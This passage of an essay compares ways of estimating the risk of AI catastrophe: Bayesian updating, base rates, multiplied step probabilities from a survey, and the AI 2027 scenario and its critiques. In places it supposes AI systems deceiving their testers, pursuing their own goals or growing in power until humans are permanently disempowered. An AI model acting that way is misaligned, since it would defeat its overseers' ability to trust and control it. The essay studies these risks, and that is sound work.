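Today's estimate should also equal the average of the estimates one expects to hold later, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose someone now says 4 percent, but thinks there is an 80 percent chance that AI will pass some milestone next year, after which they would say 10 percent. Their estimate today should be at least 8 percent, even if they would say zero after a miss.

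A forecaster can still foresee which way an estimate will probably move. A commenter on *Predictable updating about AI risk* imagined a 1 percent chance of doom every year until 2050, and none afterwards. With 27 years to go, the total risk is 23.8 percent. After ten safe years, it is 15.7 percent. The estimate falls every year unless doom arrives, in which case it jumps to 100 percent, and these possibilities average out to the original figure. Ten quiet years should therefore lower the estimate, but they don't show that the original one was foolish.

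Failing to update can also keep an estimate too high. A worried person who stops believing in one of the outcomes in *Varieties of Doom* should lower their total estimate, unless they never counted that outcome.

Rules of thumb mislead people who apply them outside the conditions that made them work. *The Crux List* discusses the disputed claim that, above some modest level, more intelligent people don't earn more or live better. If so, perhaps an AI would gain little from being smarter than humans. Mowshowitz asks whether the pattern would hold for much larger gaps, and why it holds at all. Very clever people might do no better because others resent them or because they tend to have other problems, and an AI might have neither handicap. Pessimists use a rule of thumb too, that more intelligent species dominate less intelligent ones. That rule comes from natural evolution, in which the weaker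 species did not design the stronger one. *The Crux List* also asks whether the gaps in intelligence between species are a good guide.

*Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?* asks why we should trust simple rules when detailed evaluations might fail. It leaves the question open, and the best answer probably varies from rule to rule. How a rule performs in familiar conditions is some evidence of how it will perform in unfamiliar ones. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, for example, doubts that safety methods that show no sign of working on current models will work on future ones. This is a reasonable way to rule methods out, though a method that passes could still fail on a more capable system.

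Instinct is harder to inspect than a rule because it comes without stated conditions. Bayes' rule, which *The Crux List* also mentions, can help make it explicit. A 5 percent estimate means odds of 1 to 19. If an AI deceives its testers, and such deception is three times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one, the odds become 3 to 19, or about 14 percent. The figure of three is open to argument, but to choose it the forecaster has to ask how often the same deception would occur in safe worlds. People who are sure of doom also need to explain their reasoning. *On thinking about AI risks concretely* describes asking "ok, but how exactly?" and being told that the details don't matter, and *Set Sail For Fail?* criticizes authors for often asserting the final step to extinction without much detail.

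### Bias and one-sidedness

The last group of errors consists of wishful thinking, social pressure and reasoning from the plots of fiction. *The Crux List* asks whether people are allowed to disagree with experts, and whether everyone who warns of doom is automatically wrong. Someone whose colleagues would laugh at an estimate of 40 percent may settle on 4 percent without noticing why. The pressure may run the other way among people who work on AI risk, where a low estimate may be the embarrassing one.

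Fiction can mislead people in both directions. In films, the heroes usually spot the threat in time and find its one weakness, because the audience would feel cheated otherwise. The machine also tends to hate its makers, which is more dramatic than pursuing a goal in which humans don't matter. Mowshowitz also borrows from films, naming one type of alignment after Robin Williams's genie in *Aladdin* and warning that the genie "is not strategic".

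One complaint about checks like these is that they mostly push estimates upward. This would be a fault even if every correction were sound. Suppose the right answer is 20 percent, and that five people say 10 and five say 30. Their average is right. If someone corrects only the low estimates, raising them to 20, the average rises to 25.

Mowshowitz was writing for contest judges whose highest estimate was about 50 percent, so he had little reason to discuss the mistakes of people who estimate 95 percent. He also words some items in *The Crux List* to apply to both sides, and asks whether the default should be that everything will be fine, that everything is doomed, or something else. His audience explains why he examines low estimates more closely, but readers still have to check high estimates just as hard.

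A stronger complaint is that explaining why someone holds a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. Critics of the optimists attribute their view to normalcy bias, the tendency to underestimate a disaster because life has always gone on as usual. *Against doom and pause AI* endorses an essay by the writer 1a3orn. It summarises the essay as saying that people believe in inevitable doom more because it is "a compelling meme" than because of any particular argument. Either explanation could be right about the people concerned without settling whether escaped AGIs would grow faster than humans could recapture them. Wikipedia's article *Normalcy bias* counts both underreaction and worst-case thinking as flaws, so naming the bias doesn't show which way a given person has erred.

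These questions are more useful to someone examining their own estimate, because they can recheck the step where they suspect a bias. One test is to check whether they would demand the same standard of proof for the opposite conclusion. For example, someone who rejects a five-step route to disaster as too speculative can count the steps in their own account of how everything turns out well.

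## Comparing the method with base rates, multiplied probabilities and written scenarios

Someone who distrusts long accounts of the future, including their own, can try to estimate the risk by looking up how often comparable events have ended badly, or by collecting probabilities for a short list of steps and multiplying them. Two of the winning contest entries used these methods. Written scenarios, by contrast, include far more detail than Mowshowitz asks for.

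### Starting from past cases

A reference class is a set of past cases that supplies a starting probability, or base rate, for a new one. Someone planning a new kitchen might ask how long other people's kitchens took before considering their own builder. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who thought this "outside view" was much more likely to give a realistic estimate than reasoning from the details of the case, if people apply both with equal skill. He also cites Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's observation that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it.

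Nothing quite like superhuman AGI has happened before, so Freitas-Groff used six reference classes that it loosely fits. These are his weighted averages for the fifty years after AGI arrives.

| Reference class | Extinction | Share of resources taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids | 0.005% | – |
| Governments and corporations | – | 20% |
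| Earlier major inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% (chance of transforming society) |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Consumer products | 2.3% (serious defects) | – |

His estimate of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the classes. His estimate of the share of humanity's current resources that AGI would control ranged from 5 to 60 percent. He expects the full existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, to fall between the two ranges. The gap between them is useful to know about because a forecaster who pictures a war with machines may forget that humans could lose much of their control and still survive.

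Choosing the reference class is difficult. The figure for intelligent species is more than a thousand times the figure for known threats, and each side can pick the one it likes. Critics call this "reference-class tennis". Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread still helps indicate a reasonable range, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. People who give more weight to what humans did to other animals should worry more.

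That reply seems right, but most of the forecaster's work is judging plausibility. Humans arriving on a new continent pursued goals and adapted to resistance, while asteroids do neither. To decide which of them an AGI would resemble, a forecaster has to ask what the AGI could do and who could stop it, the questions Mowshowitz would have started with.

Even within one class, the counting involves choices. No invention has ever caused human extinction, and a raw frequency of zero would be no help, so Freitas-Groff used a standard correction. It amounts to adding half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary survival to the record. After n harmless inventions the estimate is

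0.5 / (n + 1).

Counting seven threatening inventions gives a risk of 6.25 percent, and counting eighty gives 0.6 percent, which is close to the range he reports for this class. A person who groups all chemical weapons as one invention therefore estimates a much higher risk than someone who lists them separately. Adding a whole imaginary case of each kind, another common correction, would raise the 6.25 percent figure to 11 percent.

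Base rates still help forecasters avoid being swayed by a gripping story, since they provide a number before the story begins. But they are poor at distinguishing between possible futures. Freitas-Groff's six classes produce the same estimate whether one company has AGI or a million people do, and whether or not anyone has solved alignment. He recommends starting the discussion with base rates and then adjusting them, and working through events is one way to do that.

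### Multiplying uncertain steps

Alex Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* starts from a list of steps. Bates searched forum archives for models that set out the route to catastrophe and put a probability on each stage, and found eleven. They were a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and ten reviews of it, so in effect there was one model. Bates adapted its six steps to the Future Fund's version of the question and surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk. Given AGI, their pooled answers were:

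- 97.2 percent that people have strong incentives to build and use such systems
- 72.8 percent that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy
- 62.5 percent that nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task
- 85.1 percent that the AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage
- 57.0 percent that its power grows until it permanently disempowers roughly everyone
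- 87.2 percent that this amounts to an existential catastrophe

Each answer assumes the earlier steps have happened. The answers multiply to 18.7 percent, not far from the 23.2 percent that respondents gave when Bates asked for the overall risk directly.

Bates then borrowed a technique that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 on the puzzle of why we see no aliens. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for the first step, another's for the second, and so on, then multiplied the six answers. It did this 5,000 times. The headline figure was 1.6 percent. About half of the resulting "worlds" had a risk below 3 percent, while about 5 percent had a risk of 50 percent or more.

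Low answers lower the product more than high answers can raise it. Four steps at 60 percent and one at 10 percent multiply to about 1.3 percent, and a sixth step at 100 percent leaves that unchanged. With six steps, at least one answer is very low fairly often.

But the fall from 18.7 to 1.6 percent also depends on the kind of average. The headline is a geometric mean, which multiplies values and takes a root, instead of adding them and dividing. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a world with a 1 percent risk and one with a 50 percent risk:

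arithmetic mean = (1% + 50%) / 2 = 25.5%

geometric mean = √(1% × 50%) ≈ 7.1%

(Bates averaged the odds and converted the result back into a probability, which gives 9.1 percent here.)

Readers objected that people should act on the arithmetic mean, and their case is strong. In 100 worlds of each kind, we should expect one catastrophe among the first kind and 50 among the second, which is 51 in 200, or 25.5 percent. An insurer who charged for a 7 percent risk would go bankrupt. In Bates's own simulations, the arithmetic mean was about 9.7 percent. That is six times the headline figure and inside the Future Fund's band of 7 to 35 percent, so it would not have counted as a major change of view.

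Bates conceded that this choice determined whether the essay should change anyone's betting odds, and only weakly preferred the geometric mean. The main reply was that a single number doesn't show the spread. For example, suppose someone buys a house in a district where a bad electrician wired some of the homes. The house has a 50 percent chance of fire each year if he wired it, and a 1 percent chance otherwise. No house has the average risk, and the right precautions for one kind of house are wrong for the other, so it makes sense for the buyer to find out who did the wiring.

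This is good advice about planning, but it doesn't justify 1.6 percent as the answer to a question about a single probability. It also assumes that the spread of opinion among 42 people reflects the spread of risk across possible worlds. One respondent might say 50 percent because they think survival depends on future chance events. Another might say it because they think alignment is either very easy or nearly hopeless and can't tell which. The survey records the same answer for both, though only the second respondent thinks the uncertainty is about an existing fact that we could investigate.

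Bates lists further weaknesses, of which correlation between the steps is perhaps the most serious. Suppose two steps each have either a 10 or a 90 percent chance, with both values equally likely. If the two are independent, the average product is 25 percent. If they are always high together or low together, it is 41 percent. Drawing each answer from a different person removes any such correlation. The result is also sensitive to outliers. When Bates removed extreme answers at a reader's suggestion, the headline estimate rose to about 7 percent. Six steps at even odds multiply to 1.6 percent, so the original headline estimate would have been the same if all 42 people had answered 50 percent to every question.

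Multiplying probabilities does better at locating a disagreement. The fourteen respondents who called themselves at least marginally expert gave answers that multiplied to 29.6 percent. They differed most from the whole group on whether an AGI's power would grow until it disempowered everyone, which they put at 75.9 percent, compared with 57 percent overall. That answer accounts for more than half of the gap in the totals. Mowshowitz's long list of cruxes doesn't rank them by how much they contribute to a disagreement.

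However, a fixed list of steps can only measure disagreement about those steps. Bates notes that Carlsmith's model treats the problem as if there were a single AGI, so that containing it would be enough. In the d3 world of the earlier example, where many people have obedient AGIs, the danger comes from repeated releases and from competition. A forecaster would have to notice both before writing the list.

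### Writing the whole story

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-known attempt to write out the events. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues produced the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander wrote the story. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that concentrates on building AI to improve AI. In March 2027 its system becomes better than the best human programmers, and progress then becomes too fast for people to follow. When a later system shows signs of pursuing its own goals, the company's leaders must choose whether to carry on or to stop and perhaps lose a race with China.

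The team wrote the forecast in much the way Mowshowitz advises. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes them as starting from the AI of 2025 and repeatedly asking "what happens next?" They wrote forward period by period until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They drew on comments from over 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play companies and governments. They say they weren't aiming at any particular ending the first time, but they then added a second branch because they also wanted to show a more hopeful ending. By Mowshowitz's standard, writing toward a chosen ending is backward chaining, so the hopeful branch is better evidence of what could go right than of what probably will.

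In *AI 2027 Dwarkesh’s Podcast with Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott*, Mowshowitz welcomed the scenario's concrete detail because it lets people find where they disagree. He was not a neutral reader, since he had ranked the project first when he was recommending grants. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets this defence beside the sceptics' standard reply that individually plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. This is the conjunction fallacy again, and it applies fully to anyone who treats a month-by-month story as the likely future.

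The dates attracted the most criticism. titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (June 2025), examined the calculations published with the story. titotal, a computational physicist, looked at how the team predicted a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human. One version of the model extends a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The measure is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes 80 percent of the time. The forecasters started it at 15 minutes, with a first doubling after 4.5 months, and put about 40 percent of their probability on a curve where each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. All the doublings together then take

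4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The curve reaches infinity after 45 months, whatever the starting point. A Reddit user changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave mid-2026 as the most likely time for a superhuman coder. The forecasters also assigned no uncertainty to the 10 percent figure, one of the most influential numbers in the model. titotal drew six curves that arguably fit METR's data. Depending on the curve, a superhuman coder arrives in less than a year, in ten years, or never.

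In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz accepted much of this. He agreed that nearly every input should have carried more uncertainty and that the nanosecond test showed something was wrong. He would have delayed the acceleration until AIs could handle tasks of at least several minutes. But he defended the idea behind the curve. He thinks someone who can keep a project on course for a year has solved most of what makes a ten-year project hard, and that AIs may be similar. titotal doubts this, partly because AIs have many worked examples of short tasks to learn from and very few of long ones.

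Mowshowitz concluded that the criticisms changed "only the price", meaning the timing, and not the fundamental findings. His own median date was much later than 2027. He also thought titotal was holding a forecast about people to the standards of physics, when the practical alternative is usually a made-up number. That is a fair defence of publishing a rough model. The claim about timing is harder to accept, because a delay of several years can change what happens as well as when. Governments might have passed laws by then, and researchers would have had longer to work on alignment. Mowshowitz himself says that 2028 is very different from 2029, and 2035 more different still.

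The story depended on the model less than many readers thought. In comments under *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* on LessWrong, members of the team said that they had developed the two in parallel, and that the timeline model got perhaps 5 percent as much effort as the scenario. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication, but 2027 was his mode, the most likely year, and he judged that rewriting everything for a one-year delay would take too long and change little. Refuting the model therefore doesn't refute the story, though it does remove what looked like independent support for the story's dates.

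### Which approach has predicted better

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the predicted rise in the best score by mid-2025 was from 72 to 85 percent, but the actual best score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In the scenario, the leading company was three to nine months ahead of its competitors, while the team estimated the real lead at two months or less.

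The 65 percent is an average over categories, and averaging over individual predictions instead gives 75 percent. The team also admits that some of the qualitative predictions were already true when it published them. Measuring the pace assumes that events are following the story's course, only more slowly. If the pace held, the story's progression from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 once the team allows for slower growth in computing and staff.

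Forecasters surveyed on AI progress in 2025 offer a rough comparison. They expected a score of 88 percent on the same software test by the end of the year. The actual score was 81, so they overestimated it, as the story did. They did worse on revenue, underestimating the leading companies' total by about half. They weren't a clean control group, since Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* presents the survey partly as a way to track a worldview like that of AI 2027.

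Forecasts in an earlier test erred in the opposite direction. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and subject experts how AI would do on several tests by 2025. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across this question and three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent.

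The tournament is better evidence that good general forecasters can badly misjudge AI than that base rates, or any other single method, caused the mistake. Superforecasters are known for using base rates, but participants could reason however they liked. The four results are also closely related, because one underestimate of how fast language models would improve could explain them all.

Kokotajlo had his own striking success with *What 2026 Looks Like*. Writing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he imagined the following years one at a time. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander later wrote that a reader who missed the date might take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years since. Alexander was by then a co-author of the sequel, but his judgement is easy to check against the original, and few people writing in 2021 predicted those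 years as well.

How much this says about the method depends on how many others tried it. Suppose 200 people wrote such scenarios, and each had a 2 percent chance of looking impressive four years later through luck alone. The chance that at least one would is

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98 percent,

and that is the one people would remember. Kokotajlo's success is also part of why people paid attention to him later, so picking him out afterwards doesn't make a fair sample. Nor do the correct details in a single story count as separate successes, when one sound judgement about scaling up language models could produce most of them. AI 2027 is a better test, because it was already famous when its predictions came due, but it is still only one scenario. And nobody can yet compare any of these methods on the contest question itself, since forecasting benchmark scores well is some way from forecasting who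 ends up in control.

Asking what happens doesn't make people agree, either. A reader could accept several of AI 2027's premises, including that AI's abilities will keep improving quickly and that AI may automate AI research, and still reject the story's next step. Perhaps the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly capability improves. Automated research might also stop short of superintelligence, especially if AI does much better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. In the story, OpenBrain gets around slow institutions by using its AI mainly inside the company, to build better AI. Whether a real company could do the same depends heavily on how much of AI research is open-ended work that nobody can quickly check.
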